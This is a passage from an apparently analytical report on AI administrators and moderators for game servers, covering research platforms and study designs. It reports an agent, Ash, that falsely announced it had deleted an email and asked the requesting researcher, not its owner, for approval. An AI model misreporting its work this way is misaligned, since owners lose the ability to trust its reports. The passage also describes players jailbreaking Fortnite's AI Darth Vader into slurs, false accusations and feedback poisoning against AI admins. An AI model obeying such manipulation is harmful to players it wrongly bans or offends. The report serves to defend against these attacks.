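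The clearest public case with victims involves Minecraft's chat reporting system. According to Windows Central's *A Minecraft exploit is reportedly allowing co-ordinated attackers to get any Xbox*, attackers fabricated offensive messages and reported innocent players for them, and Microsoft banned the players' Xbox accounts. One victim, the video creator GhillieMaster, said he had been playing a different game and had never messaged another player. LevelUp's *Trolls can ban your Xbox account with a dangerous Minecraft exploit* reports 21 suspensions on his account. Much of this rests on his word, and Windows Central presents the exploit as unconfirmed. It blames automated enforcement and argues that a human reviewer could easily have checked whether he was playing Minecraft at the time.

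Mojang's support pages describe human investigators who look for misunderstandings, but some streamers have still been banned after mass reports, according to Sportskeeda's *Players point out major flaw in Minecraft reporting system*. Part of the problem is technical. Ada explains in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, Girlboss* that Mojang can't fully trust messages from players' computers or independent servers. The owner of a community server has an advantage because the server keeps its own chat log. If Kell accuses Wren of making a threat, the AI admin can look for it there.

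Griefers could also corrupt an AI admin that learned from players' reactions, as pranksters did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A small group would be enough, since a single enthusiast supplied much of Cobot's feedback. An AI admin that learned from praise could learn to act on one clique's grudges even if nobody lied to it.

### AI characters that players fool for fun

Most public stories about players outwitting AI in games involve characters, not admins, and few have a clear victim. On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added an AI version of the Star Wars villain Darth Vader to its shooting game Fortnite. Players who defeated him could recruit him to their squad and talk to him, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies. He went live at 7 am Eastern time, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025). By 8:30, people were sharing a clip of a streamer getting him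 to swear, and 40 minutes later another clip showed him using homophobic slurs.

Epic announced a fix for the swearing at 11:19. The company said it had made the fix within 30 minutes of the incident, in a statement included in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. But Kotaku reported that players then found other ways to make the AI Darth Vader say slurs.

The streamer's squad laughed when Vader swore, and most of the players who provoked him seem to have been having fun rather than griefing anyone. But the slurs can hurt gay players who hear them in the game or see the clips. Vader also made offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people more generally, according to PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025). Dark Horizons repeats an unconfirmed claim that he killed players on his own side after a taunt. This would have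 been griefing through the agent if someone had provoked him to get teammates killed, but the claim doesn't include any such plan.

A player could provoke Fortnite's AI Darth Vader just to spoil the game for the rest of the squad. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that, according to Epic, Vader eventually leaves the squad if a player repeatedly tries to make him break the rules, and that player can't recruit him again in the same session. The other squad members lose him too, even if they did nothing wrong.

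In Where Winds Meet, an online game from Everstone Studio, AI characters set tasks and send gifts to players who complete them. PCGamesN reports that players talked the characters into treating unfinished tasks as done. The players gained a few gifts, and there is no sign that anyone else lost anything.

A case from August 2026 also lacks an obvious victim. *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* (Zotomayor, 2026) reports that players of an AI chat game based on the Atelier Ryza series used loopholes to get explicit replies from its chatbot. The developer, Spiral AI, warned them to stop. The players may have harmed the company's reputation, but they were not using the chatbot against one another.

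The same tricks would harm other players if an AI character controlled their belongings. An AI admin that takes Kell's word that he has finished a task might also take his word that Wren has agreed to give him her tools. More games may soon face this problem. GameRevolution's *Epic Games Adds Chat-Enabled AI NPCs To Fortnite* reports that Epic now lets developers build their own talking characters in Fortnite. If a developer let one of these characters hand out a scarce prize, a player who fooled it would deprive someone else of the prize.

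### What a test should count

To find out how well an AI admin resists manipulation, researchers need to plan their attempts in advance and record all of them, including the failures. They should measure at least five things:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Successes per attempt | Share of planned manipulations that lead to the harmful action |
| Harm to third parties | How many other players the action affects, and what each of them loses |
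| Time to detection | Time between the harmful action and the moment someone notices it |
| Reversal | Share of harms that staff undo, and how long victims wait |
| Legitimate requests refused | Share of comparable honest requests that the admin turns down |

Even a low success rate can be dangerous if griefers can try repeatedly. If a manipulation works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, a griefer who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real griefers also learn from their failures, so researchers should let some testers adapt their approach over several days and report those results separately.

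Researchers should measure harm from the server's state, not the admin's reports. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, Ash announced that it had deleted a secret email, but Ash's owner could still see it in the mailbox. An AI admin could similarly tell Wren that it had lifted her ban when it hadn't. The victims in such tests should be volunteers or the researchers' own accounts, since staging attacks on players who haven't consented raises ethical problems.

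Two accidents from 2026 show how much the time taken to detect wrongful bans can vary. *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that an update to the shooting game Apex Legends on 18 November wrongly banned about 1,000 players, and that the developer, Respawn, reversed the bans within days. *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026), published on 7 July, describes a bug that began in May and may have caused about 8,200 wrongful bans. Someone who lost an account at the end of May could have been without it for five weeks. A griefer's victims might wait even longer, because a single false ban is harder to notice than thousands.

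Staff may reverse mistakes faster for some victims than for others. In September 2026, the Call of Duty team admitted that its anti-cheat software had wrongly banned a professional player and said it had quickly lifted the ban. Parreno (2026), in *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player*, asked whether someone who wasn't a streamer would have received the same treatment. A test should therefore include both popular victims and victims unknown on the server.

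To measure how often the admin refuses legitimate requests, researchers should match every false accusation in a test with a true one in similar words. Suppose a server receives 1,000 requests a week, of which ten are manipulative. A strict admin grants 2% of the manipulative requests and refuses 30% of the honest ones, while a lenient admin grants 20% and refuses 2%. In an average week, the strict admin does almost no harm but refuses 297 honest requests, while the lenient one does harm twice and refuses about 20. Most owners would probably prefer the lenient admin if the harm is a ten-minute ban, but the strict one if the harm is revealing a child's address.

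### What each defence costs honest players

The most reliable protection against an impostor is ordinary code that checks permissions before the server runs any command the model has chosen. The code can look up the requesting player by account ID, not display name, and block anything that player's rank doesn't allow. Instructions to the model aren't enough because, as Shapira and colleagues explain, a language model receives its instructions and everything else it reads as one stream of text, so it can't reliably tell which parts come from the owner.

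Permission checks make the admin less useful to honest players with low ranks. A newcomer couldn't ask it to clear a landslide from his own doorway if his rank didn't include the "fill" command. The checks would stop Kell from ordering a ban, but players of any rank need to be able to complain, so Kell could still try to get someone banned with a false accusation.

The server can similarly protect stored rules by giving the admin only a copy that the owner has approved. Ash's attacker could then have edited the shared document without changing what Ash enforced. But players who agreed on a new rule for the forest would have to wait for the owner to approve it.

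To guard against false reports, the admin could ban people only when the server's records support the accusation. This would leave some real victims without help, since those records don't include abuse in a voice call on another service. The owner could ask victims for proof instead, but many would give up. One of Yin and colleagues' interviewees said they would report almost nobody if they had to fill in a form on a website.

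Limiting each player's requests would keep Kell from using up the admin's time and budget, but it would be hardest on newcomers, who have the most questions. If the admin learns from feedback, the owner could also cap how much each account's feedback counts. Regulars who know the server well would then have no more influence than newcomers, and Kell could get around the cap by opening more accounts.

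Human approval helps only if it comes from someone other than the person making the request. In Shapira and colleagues' study, Ash asked for confirmation before it wiped its own email setup, but it asked the researcher who had requested the wipe instead of its owner. The person who approves a punishment can also be wrong. The shooting game WARDOGS combines AI detection with human review, and in September 2026 a human moderator permanently banned a streamer who had reported a cheater, apparently after confusing the two. The developer quickly lifted the ban, according to *新作FPSの「AIアンチチート」で有名配信者が誤BAN、CEOが謝罪* (yasimas, 2026).

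For honest players, the main drawback of human approval is delay. If the only human admin is asleep, a player Kell is harassing may have to put up with it until morning. Kell could also lengthen the queue by filing dozens of complaints. Owners could reduce the delay by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as permanent bans or releasing private information.

The AI admin could then impose short, reversible punishments by itself. A ten-minute limit on bans, like the one in AIServerHost, means that a successful lie keeps Wren off the server for ten minutes rather than permanently. But a player who really did threaten her can also return after ten minutes, and six successful lies in a row would keep her out for an hour. The owner could prevent repeated bans by allowing only one automatic ban per player per day, but a real abuser who had already served that ban could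 carry on until a human admin arrived.

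## Research platforms that put several people and an agent in one game

To find out whether a limit like one automatic ban per day does more good than harm, researchers would have to watch many groups of players quarrel under different limits. An ordinary Minecraft server is poorly suited to this. To compare an AI admin that clears land as soon as anyone asks with one that consults the neighbours first, researchers need several people on the server at once, because someone playing alone has nobody to disagree with. Both versions of the agent must have the same powers, and the researchers must know what those powers are. The software should also assign groups to the two versions at random, because otherwise the most patient players might all end up with the same one.

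The researchers also need a record of everything the players said and did, and of everything the agent received, chose and wrote. If they can replay a session, they can show a quarrel to judges who weren't there. They should also be able to swap the agent's language model without changing anything else. Otherwise they can't tell whether a result came from the rule about neighbours or from the particular model they used, and they may be unable to continue the study if the provider withdraws that model.

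### A shared Minecraft world with spoken conversation

Terao, Sagara and colleagues (2026), in *EMIP*, describe a platform that provides most of this. People join a Minecraft server with the ordinary game program and a voice extension. AI agents join through Mineflayer, a widely used tool that lets a program control a Minecraft character.

An agent's turn begins when EMIP collects information about the world and removes whatever is too far away or hidden behind blocks, so the agent receives roughly what a player standing there could see. EMIP stamps each observation with the game's internal time. The researcher's own program then stores the observation in the agent's memory and passes it to a language model, along with a transcript of what people have said. The model's actions go back to the server as short pieces of code, and its words as synthetic speech.

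The agent keeps receiving sound while it talks or works, so a player can shout "not those trees" while the agent is explaining its plan. The researcher's program determines whether the agent stops. Most plugins on community servers read typed chat, where nobody can interrupt this way.

Researchers can also use EMIP's memory to reconstruct what the agent believed at any earlier moment. If the agent cut down saplings that Wren had planted, they could check whether it had ever been close enough to see them. A server log would show only that the saplings had disappeared. But the memory holds only what the researcher's program stored, so a fault in that program could make an agent look more ignorant than it was.

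A separate management program lets the researcher load a saved world, mark a moment and replay what happened from there. It can also speed up time, but this is of little use in a study with people because they still talk at normal speed.

Researchers using EMIP still have to supply the language model, the instructions, the task, the players and the random assignment. EMIP also doesn't come with an AI admin. Its agents act through a character that walks, mines and carries things like any other player, while administrator commands go through the management program. To study an AI admin, a researcher would have to connect an agent to that program and decide which commands the model may run.

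Terao and colleagues give three examples rather than a controlled study, each with one person and one agent speaking Japanese. In one, the person stands beside a lever to hold a shutter open while the agent fetches materials and makes a diamond pickaxe. In another, the two talk over each other while deciding whether to make a bucket or an iron pickaxe. Tests of how well the platform performs with several participants connected are future work. The examples show that an agent can talk and work with one willing partner, which is much easier than dealing with five people who want different things.

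Another Minecraft platform focuses more on replay. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes software that lets a person join from a web browser and build a house with an AI agent in 15 minutes. The software records video from both points of view. Afterwards, the person can watch the recordings side by side and ask GPT-4 questions, such as why the agent kept chopping wood when there was already enough. GPT-4 answers from a file of events and a description of the agent, without access to the video.

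On a community server, a tool like this could give Wren something close to an appeal hearing, but the explanation would come from a different model than the one that acted. One of the testbed's two agents follows a decision tree, and the log records the branch behind each action, so a researcher can check GPT-4's explanation against it. The other agent uses a language model and has no branches to check, so GPT-4 might give a plausible reason unrelated to the decision. Gu and colleagues propose a user study but don't report one, and they leave work with several people for later.

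### AI advisers for teams of three

Gu and colleagues built their own testbed partly because they found an older one, Project Malmo, cumbersome to set up. Malmo is open-source software that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2016 for AI experiments in Minecraft. It became the starting point for some of the largest experiments with human teams and AI in the game. According to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a review of such testbeds, researchers built several versions of Malmo for ASIST (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

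In ASIST's third study, teams of three people searched a partly collapsed building for victims. Each team had a medic who could diagnose and stabilise victims, an engineer who could clear rubble, and a transporter who moved fastest and could detect from a distance whether anyone was in a room. The medic could stabilise a critically injured victim only if a teammate stood nearby, so teams had to coordinate.

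The study had 113 teams, and each played two 17-minute missions. Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser, and the other 84 were split equally among six AI advisers. The AI advisers could follow what each player saw and did, and they had the players' answers to earlier surveys. They could only give advice about teamwork. They had no character in the game, couldn't rescue anyone and had no information about where undiscovered victims were.

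Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind*, used tests of skills such as navigation, gaming and reading emotions to sort teams by their potential. They found that AI advice strongly improved the results of low-potential teams. This is the best evidence from these platforms that an agent can help a group of real people, but the comparison groups were small. Of the teams the researchers could classify, only about 13 had no adviser and 14 had a human one, and only some of those had low potential. The analysis also combined all six AI advisers, so it can't show which of them helped. The benefit for low-potential teams also doesn't mean that the average team gained anything.

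For the fourth study, the programme's developers made the servers start automatically as players arrived, so many teams could play at once without staff. Teams had to defuse bombs by using coloured tools in the right order. Some bombs needed three colours, but each player could carry only two. Teams completed 1,095 missions, each with one of two AI advisers. Because only 276 people took part, one of them 131 times, the study provides much less independent evidence than 1,095 missions with different players would.

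*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined how those players rated their teams and advisers. Teams with higher potential rated both more highly. Their better scores accounted for 33% to 76% of the difference in teamwork ratings, but no more than 14% of the difference in adviser ratings. Players seem to have judged the adviser mostly on something other than how well the team did. A server owner who asks players whether they like the AI admin may therefore learn very little about whether it helps them.

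Everyone in an ASIST team wanted the same high score, so the advisers never had to disappoint one player to please another. A researcher could change that by giving players private goals, such as a bonus for one player for reaching every victim quickly and a bonus for another for keeping the whole team out of dangerous rooms. ASIST's data and much of its software are public, and other researchers still use them. *TRIBE* (2026), for instance, analyses the teams' recorded communication to predict how well they performed.

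### Random assignment and shared feedback

*Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) has the best tools of these platforms for running an experiment, though it isn't a game. A researcher writes the whole study in a single text file, which sets out the pages people see, how the software groups them, which language model they meet and what instructions it has. Pairit can then assign people to conditions at random, keep the conditions equal in size, and put a whole group in the same condition. Assigning whole groups matters for a shared game world, where everyone meets the same admin.

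The researcher also decides when the agent speaks. The agent can respond to every message, greet people as they arrive or wait for a set number of messages. It can also edit a shared document, change the study's stored settings or end the discussion. Pairit records the model's name and settings, its instructions, the conversation so far and its raw output, which an ordinary Minecraft log lacks. Even so, another laboratory could repeat the study exactly only if the provider still offered the same version of the model.

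Ju and Aral write that any number of people and agents can take part, but their large studies used pairs. In one, 2,234 recruits made advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. In another, 2,500 people negotiated in pairs, and some had help from an AI. These studies show that the basic design can handle many small groups, but not how well it would handle one large, quarrelsome group. Ju and Aral co-founded the company that runs Pairit, so a test by another laboratory would be useful.

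A researcher can add a small browser game to a Pairit study, but the game has to fit in one megabyte and can't contact other servers directly. Tomas, Wren and an agent could negotiate over a simple map of the forest, but they couldn't walk through it in Minecraft.

*Hybrid Team Tetris* (McDowell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2025) offers a much simpler way to study an agent that learns from several people. On its platform, first presented in 2022, each of two people watches two AI agents play separate games of Tetris and presses Enter when an agent makes a move they like. The agent learns from this approval. A fifth agent learns from the other four, so it depends on both people's feedback, though neither person gives it orders.

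The platform also allows hidden rules that only some players know. Under one such rule, clearing a row with more than three yellow squares earns ten times the usual bonus. If only one player knew this rule, the two players would start to approve of different moves, and a researcher could see whose preferences the fifth agent adopted. This would be an easy way to test the problem that worried Cobot's designers, who expected a few enthusiasts to give most of the feedback. However, McDowell and colleagues don't report a study, and a bad move in Tetris doesn't destroy anyone's home or a forest.

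### Live servers and live characters

All of these platforms bring people into a world that the researchers control. *HEAPCRAFT* (Müller, Frey and Kapadia, 2015) instead used existing worlds, collecting 3,451 hours of play from 908 people on 43 Minecraft servers, an average of just under four hours per person. The software recorded nearly every aspect of the game, and its developers offered the data to other researchers on request.

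HeapCraft had no AI agent, but its way of recruiting servers is still useful. The researchers gave server administrators tools they would want anyway, in return for data. Researchers could offer an AI admin in a similar exchange, since many owners would like help with tedious work. The owners who accepted would probably already like the idea of an AI admin, so their servers might not resemble others.

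*Bounded Autonomy* (Guo, Wang et al., 2026) describes a commercial online game that already has language-model characters in rooms full of players. Each character belongs to one player and disappears when that player logs out. Every 40 seconds, or sooner if something happens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses what the character does next. The player can whisper a suggestion, which the character carries out in its own way.

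If Tomas and Wren disagreed in this game, their characters could argue with each other, but neither character would have to decide between them. The design avoids the main difficulty of an AI admin and creates a new one, because characters can keep setting each other off. Guo and colleagues control this by making each further reply less likely:

*P*(*s*) = max(0, 1 − 0.2(*s* − 1))

Here *s* is the position of a remark or action in the chain, and *P*(*s*) is the probability that a character replies to it. The first always gets a reply, the second gets one 80% of the time, and the sixth never does.

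The researchers tested the rule with five characters in one room. Without it, all 20 chains continued to the safety limit of ten steps. With it, all 20 stopped after two to six steps, averaging 4.4. The formula allows no replies after the sixth step, so short chains were expected. The more important result is that none of the unrestricted chains stopped by itself. The two Discord agents that kept answering each other had a similar problem. A server with more than one AI agent would need a limit like this, at least to control model fees.

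Guo and colleagues also tested how the game turns a character's intention into one of 378 permitted actions. They wrote 100 intentions, and a human judge decided whether the software's first choice for each was reasonable. The judge accepted 39 of 45 choices for social actions with dialogue, but only 19 of 30 for gestures toward another character. The software turned a gentle pat on the shoulder into a touch on the neck, and matched a request to take a photo together to an action with explicit content. When the researchers removed the 20 most explicit actions, the number of reasonable gesture choices fell to 16, partly because other intimate gestures took their place.

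This matters for AI admins because a list of permitted actions is also the main safeguard in plugins like AIServerHost. An agent can stay within its list and still choose an action that another player would hate. So the server owner has to consider both whether each action is safe when the model picks it correctly and what happens when the model picks the wrong one.

Although the game is live, these results come from controlled sessions and requests the researchers wrote. The evidence from players consists of two interviews. One player said the character seemed "inauthentic" when it said things its owner wouldn't.

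### Simulated players

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers simulate them with language models. Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, built a program called COSMOS that simulates social network users rather than game players. Each of the 30 simulated users has a personality, an age, political views and other traits, and writes posts and comments about subjects such as abortion and climate change.

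COSMOS produces every conversation twice, once without moderation and once with it. Both runs use the same random settings, so a simulated user who receives the same text writes the same reply. Any difference between the runs must therefore start with the moderation, even if it appears later in messages from a user the moderator never contacted. Researchers can't do this with people, because a person can't go through the same conversation twice under identical conditions.

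The strictest policy banned users after their second toxic message. It cut the total amount of toxicity by about half, but it also removed 45% of all posts and comments. Deleting 45% of the messages at random would have reduced the total by about 45%, so most of the improvement came from having fewer messages. Warnings that the model wrote freely for each user removed no messages and reduced toxicity by up to 11%, though they had no effect in one of the five simulations. The effect of a standard warning ranged from a 6% reduction to a 5% increase.

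These figures aren't a sound basis for an owner to choose a punishment. Fidone and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the messages were not believable as social media posts, and they have not checked whether real people respond to moderation the same way. The simulated users have no friends or enemies and never stop posting on their own, and a banned user never returns under another name. On a game server, a ban might fail because the player comes back with a new account or because the player's friends leave in protest.

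The simulation also seems to make people too predictable. Less agreeable users wrote more toxic messages, but the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was stronger among simulated users (−0.32) than in Reddit data (−0.18). A real player who is usually calm may still get angry when someone burns down a house, and a study of AI admins needs to include such outbursts.

Simulations are more useful when researchers can compare them with people who did the same task. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) describes VIRT-LAB, a program in which language models play a rescue team in a simple two-dimensional world. The researchers evaluated it against ASIST's human data and gave the simulated players a survey adapted from the one the real players answered. Ju and Aral are also developing simulated participants for Pairit, so that researchers can rehearse a study before they recruit anyone.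 They warn that such participants may imitate the way people talk without capturing the social dynamics of a real team. The choice of model also affects the results, as it did with the simulated users in Muses-Bench.

Tests with simulated players could show, with little effort, that an AI admin obeys anyone who claims to be the owner or forgets a request after a hundred messages. They are much weaker evidence about whether real players will accept the admin's decisions, because simulated players don't lose anything.

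### What the platforms still lack

| Platform | People per agent | Players | Agent's powers | Random assignment | Open code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMIP | One in the examples, more by design | No study yet | Talks, moves, mines and builds through a character | Researcher must add it | Yes |
| Testbed by Gu and colleagues | One | No study yet | Gathers materials and makes tools; one version also places blocks | Researcher must add it | Yes |
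| ASIST | Three | Recruited | Gives advice | Researchers assigned teams to advisers in the third study | Yes, apart from Minecraft itself |
| Pairit | One in the team studies, any number by design | Recruited | Talks, edits documents, ends discussions | Built in | Source is public, but studies run on the company's servers |
| Hybrid Team Tetris | Two for the shared agent | No study yet | Plays Tetris | Researcher must add it | Yes |
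| HeapCraft | No agent | Live, on community servers | None | None | Yes |
| Bounded Autonomy | One | Live game, but tests without players | Talks and chooses from 378 actions | Only between settings in controlled tests | None announced |
| COSMOS | No people | Simulated | Warns and bans | Paired simulations instead | Yes |

No platform in the table has put one agent with an admin's powers in charge of several real people who want different things. ASIST comes closest in the number of people per agent, but its advisers had no power and its players had no reason to disagree. The agents that can act on a shared world have each worked with one person at a time or for a single owner.

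None of the experiments includes absent players either. Everyone joins for a session and leaves when it ends, so nobody can log in the next morning and find that the forest has gone. To reproduce Wren's situation, a study would have to keep the same world open for days or weeks and let people come and go. That would give players time to build things they cared about and a griefer time to learn how the agent behaves.

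Much of the necessary software already exists. A researcher could add an AI admin to a Minecraft server, store its observations as EMIP does, record every model call as Pairit does, and offer server owners useful tools in return for data, as HeapCraft did. It would be harder to find enough owners who will let a researcher decide which agent runs their server.

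## Finding out what an AI moderator causes

If enough owners let a researcher choose which agent runs their server, comparing the servers could show what the agent changes. No study has yet isolated the effect of a language-model admin on a community server. The nearest evidence comes from Call of Duty, from Minecraft servers that people run without AI, and from a trial of chatbots on Reddit.

To find out what an AI moderator caused, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They can't observe that, so they estimate it from other servers, other players or other weeks. Four study designs can do this, and each depends on an assumption that may be false.

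### Staggered rollouts

Suppose a hosting company puts an AI moderator on half its servers in March and on the rest in June. Until June, the second half shows roughly what would have happened on the first half without the moderator. The company counts reports of abuse per 100 player-hours, because more play can lead to more reports even if players behave no worse.

| | Before March | After March | Change |
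|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with the AI moderator | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| Servers still waiting for it | 11 | 10 | −1 |

Reports fell by 4 on the servers with the moderator, but they also fell by 1 on the servers without it, perhaps because the school holidays had ended. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the second change from the first:

(8 − 12) − (10 − 11) = −3

The moderator therefore prevented about 3 reports per 100 player-hours, assuming that the report rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups without it. The company can check whether the two groups' rates rose and fell together in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, though something other than the moderator could still have affected only one group in March.

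The assumption is weakest when owners choose when to install the moderator, because many will do so after a bad month. A server might normally have 8 reports per 100 player-hours. A feud pushes the number up to 12, the owner installs an AI moderator, and the feud then ends on its own. Reports return to 8, and the moderator seems to have worked. Subtracting the change on quieter servers doesn't correct for this, because they had no feud. A better design would start with owners who all want the moderator and draw lots for who gets it first.

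When servers get the moderator on different dates, researchers should compare each new group only with servers that don't have it yet. Suppose they instead compare the June servers with the March servers, which have had the moderator for three months. If players on the March servers are still getting used to it, their reports may still be falling, and the moderator will look less effective than it is.

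### Players on either side of a threshold

The MCAI plugin gives players a red card, which lets an admin remove them, when their behaviour score reaches −60. A player at −61 has behaved almost the same as one at −59, but only the player at −61 faces removal. A regression discontinuity design compares how players just above and just below the threshold behave over the following month.

This works if nothing else changes at −60 and players can't control which side they land on. Players can see their scores, so a troublemaker could stop at −55 and wait for the score to recover. The players just short of the threshold would then be craftier than those past it. Researchers can check for this by counting the players at each score. An unusually large number just short of −60 would suggest that players were avoiding the card.

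Human approval complicates the comparison because an admin might spare friends. Researchers should therefore compare everyone who crossed the threshold with everyone who nearly did, whether or not the admin removed them. If the admin removed 80% of those who crossed it, and the group as a whole later committed 4 fewer offences per 100 hours than those who nearly crossed it, removal prevented about 4 / 0.8 = 5 offences per 100 hours among the players it affected.

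The result would apply only to borderline players, so it would reveal little about the effect of removing someone who makes violent threats, or about whether the server is better off with an AI moderator at all. A server with forty regulars might have only one or two players near −60 in a year, so researchers would need to combine data from hundreds of servers that use the same threshold.

### Chance in matchmaking

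Many games put strangers together, and researchers can use the element of chance in who meets whom. Suppose a server runs building contests and pairs players at random. Wren might get a polite partner or Kell, who insults people in most contests. Finding that people insult others more when their partners do isn't enough to show that insults spread, because Wren may have started the argument, or both partners may be angry at the same cheat.

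The solution is to use the partner's record from contests with other people, which nothing in the current contest can have influenced. Researchers call such a record an instrumental variable. If partners with bad records are 20 percentage points more likely to insult someone, and people paired with them are 2 points more likely to do so, then a partner's insults raise a player's own chance of insulting someone by 2 / 20, or 10 percentage points. This assumes that the partner's record affects the player only through insults in this contest. If people with bad records also wreck their partners' buildings, the estimated effect of insults will wrongly include the effect of anger that the wrecking caused.

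Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2024), in *Uncovering the Viral Nature of Toxicity in Competitive Online Video Games*, applied this method to Call of Duty: Warzone. They used ToxMod's verdicts from September and October 2023 and compared each player with that player's own average. In two-player teams that the game's software put together, a teammate's toxic speech raised a player's chance of toxic speech by 2.9 percentage points, about 29 times the 0.1% average for such players. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 5.2 points. For all two-player teams, including friends who chose to play together, the increase was 7.4 points.

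The Warzone study took each teammate's record from both earlier and later matches. This is a weakness, because an insult today could make the teammate ruder next week and so change the record. *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2025) used only earlier matches. It covered 4.5 million players in the first month of Modern Warfare III, and measured both how abuse spread and how long players took to start another match.

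| Source of the abuse | Extra hours before the next match | Rise in the player's own chance of abuse, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent | 61 after a loss, 24 after a win | 14 after a loss, 5 after a win |
| A teammate assigned by the software | 18 after a loss, 23 after a win | About 2 |
| A friend in the same party | No significant effect | 60 to 69 |

Players normally took an average of about four hours to start another match, counting both people who continued at once and people who came back the next day. Abuse from friends didn't significantly delay them, but they were very likely to join in, which suggests the friends were insulting somebody else. The figure of about 2 points for assigned teammates is close to the 2.9 points in Warzone, and this agreement is the best reason to believe that abuse spreads between strangers.

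The estimate of 61 hours deserves less confidence because an opponent's record had very little influence on whether the data showed a player hearing abuse. The number of abusive opponents recorded was only 0.0082 higher when ToxMod had always flagged the opponent than when it had never flagged them. The method divides by this number, so it multiplies any other influence of the record by about 120. If opponents with bad records also played more roughly, and this alone delayed the next match by six minutes, the estimate would be about 12 hours too high.

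Technical problems also left 34.6% of the flagged remarks without a list of who heard them. Morrier and colleagues argue that these gaps are probably random and make little difference, but random gaps would weaken the link between an opponent's record and the recorded abuse without changing how long players stayed away. Because the estimates are calculated by dividing by the strength of that link, they would be about 50% too large. Correcting for this would probably not remove the differences between friends, strangers and opponents.

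ToxMod could account for some of the spread, since it closely analyzes only conversations with warning signs. An abusive teammate may trigger analysis of the whole conversation, so that ToxMod detects remarks from others that it would otherwise have missed. Using the teammate's record can't correct for this, because teammates with bad records are the most likely to trigger that analysis.

### Assigning whole servers or weeks

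If abuse spreads, an AI moderator that mutes one player also changes how that player's teammates behave. Researchers use the term interference for cases where one player's treatment affects other players' outcomes. Interference biases the simplest experiment, in which the moderator watches a random half of the players on a server. Suppose both halves start at 12 reports per 100 player-hours. The watched half falls to 8, and the unwatched half falls to 10 because those players hear fewer insults. Comparing the two halves gives a difference of 2, although the moderator reduced reports among the watched players by 4.

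Researchers can avoid this by giving the moderator to everyone on some servers and to nobody on others. The drawback is that players on the same server resemble one another. They share rules, friends and feuds, so the fortieth player adds much less information than the first. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this resemblance as the share of all variation between players that comes from differences between servers. With *m* players on each server, the sample loses information by a factor called the design effect:

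design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With twenty servers of 40 players each and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, so the 800 players provide about as much information as 800 / 2.95, or 271, unrelated players. If 30% of players normally report someone each month, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups of servers would be about 11 percentage points. A researcher who ignored the resemblance between players on the same server would calculate about 6 points and might report a chance difference as an effect.

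Recruiting more players per server hardly helps. With 400 players on each of the twenty servers, the total rises to 8,000, but they provide only as much information as about 382 independent players. This effective number could not exceed 20 / 0.05 = 400, however many players each server had. Doubling the number of servers, with 40 players on each, raises it from 271 to 542. Researchers should therefore focus on persuading more owners to take part, even if their servers are fairly small.

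An owner with only one server can toss a coin every Monday to decide whether the AI moderates that week. The same people play in both kinds of week, so differences between servers don't matter. But the design assumes that one week's moderation doesn't affect the next. A permanent ban violates this assumption because the banned player is also missing from later weeks without the AI. The owner could limit bans to the current week and exclude data from the first two days of each week. A player could still save his worst behaviour for weeks when the AI is off. The sample is also small, since twelve weeks provide only twelve coin tosses, however many messages players send.

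### Moderation in Call of Duty

Activision's introduction of ToxMod resembles a staggered rollout, with North America starting on 30 August 2023 and most other regions on 10 November. For the ten weeks in between, players outside North America, such as those in Britain, could show what would have happened in North America without ToxMod. The November date is less useful because Modern Warfare III came out the same day. If British players became ruder or politer that week, the cause could have been ToxMod, the new game or the new players it attracted.

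The same thing happened a year later, when Activision added French and German to its voice moderation at the launch of Black Ops 6 in October 2024. Researchers could compare German speakers with Polish speakers, since both got the new game but only German speakers got voice moderation in their language. They would have to assume that the game affected both groups equally. They would also need to use players' reports to measure abuse, because ToxMod has no counts for a language it doesn't cover. Another opportunity arose in November 2025, when Activision announced that voice moderation would soon begin in Australia and New Zealand.

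The best estimates of how punishment affects Call of Duty players predate ToxMod. *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Li, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2024) studied Modern Warfare II players whom others reported between February and April 2023 and whom human moderators later punished. The study relied on differences in how long the moderators took to act. One comparison was between players punished on the day of the report and players who had to wait at least a week, whose behavior in the meantime showed how offenders act before any punishment. The other compared players punished within three days with players punished after at least a week, using each player's behavior in the week after punishment.

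| Offence | Reports per match: punished at once or not yet | Days played: punished at once or not yet | Reports per match: fast or slow punishment | Days played: fast or slow punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | −70% | −11% | −61% | −9% |
| Offensive text chat | −31% | −5% | −42% | +10% |
| Offensive username | −46% | −4% | −36% | +7% |
| Offensive voice chat | −25% to −30%, depending on severity | −12% | −30% | +1% |

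Punished players received far fewer reports, especially when the punishment came quickly. But some of this effect didn't require players to decide to behave better. Moderators replaced offensive usernames with generic ones, so no offensive name was left to report. They could also mute players who had abused others by voice. Cheaters usually received a temporary or permanent ban, which probably explains part of why they played on fewer days.

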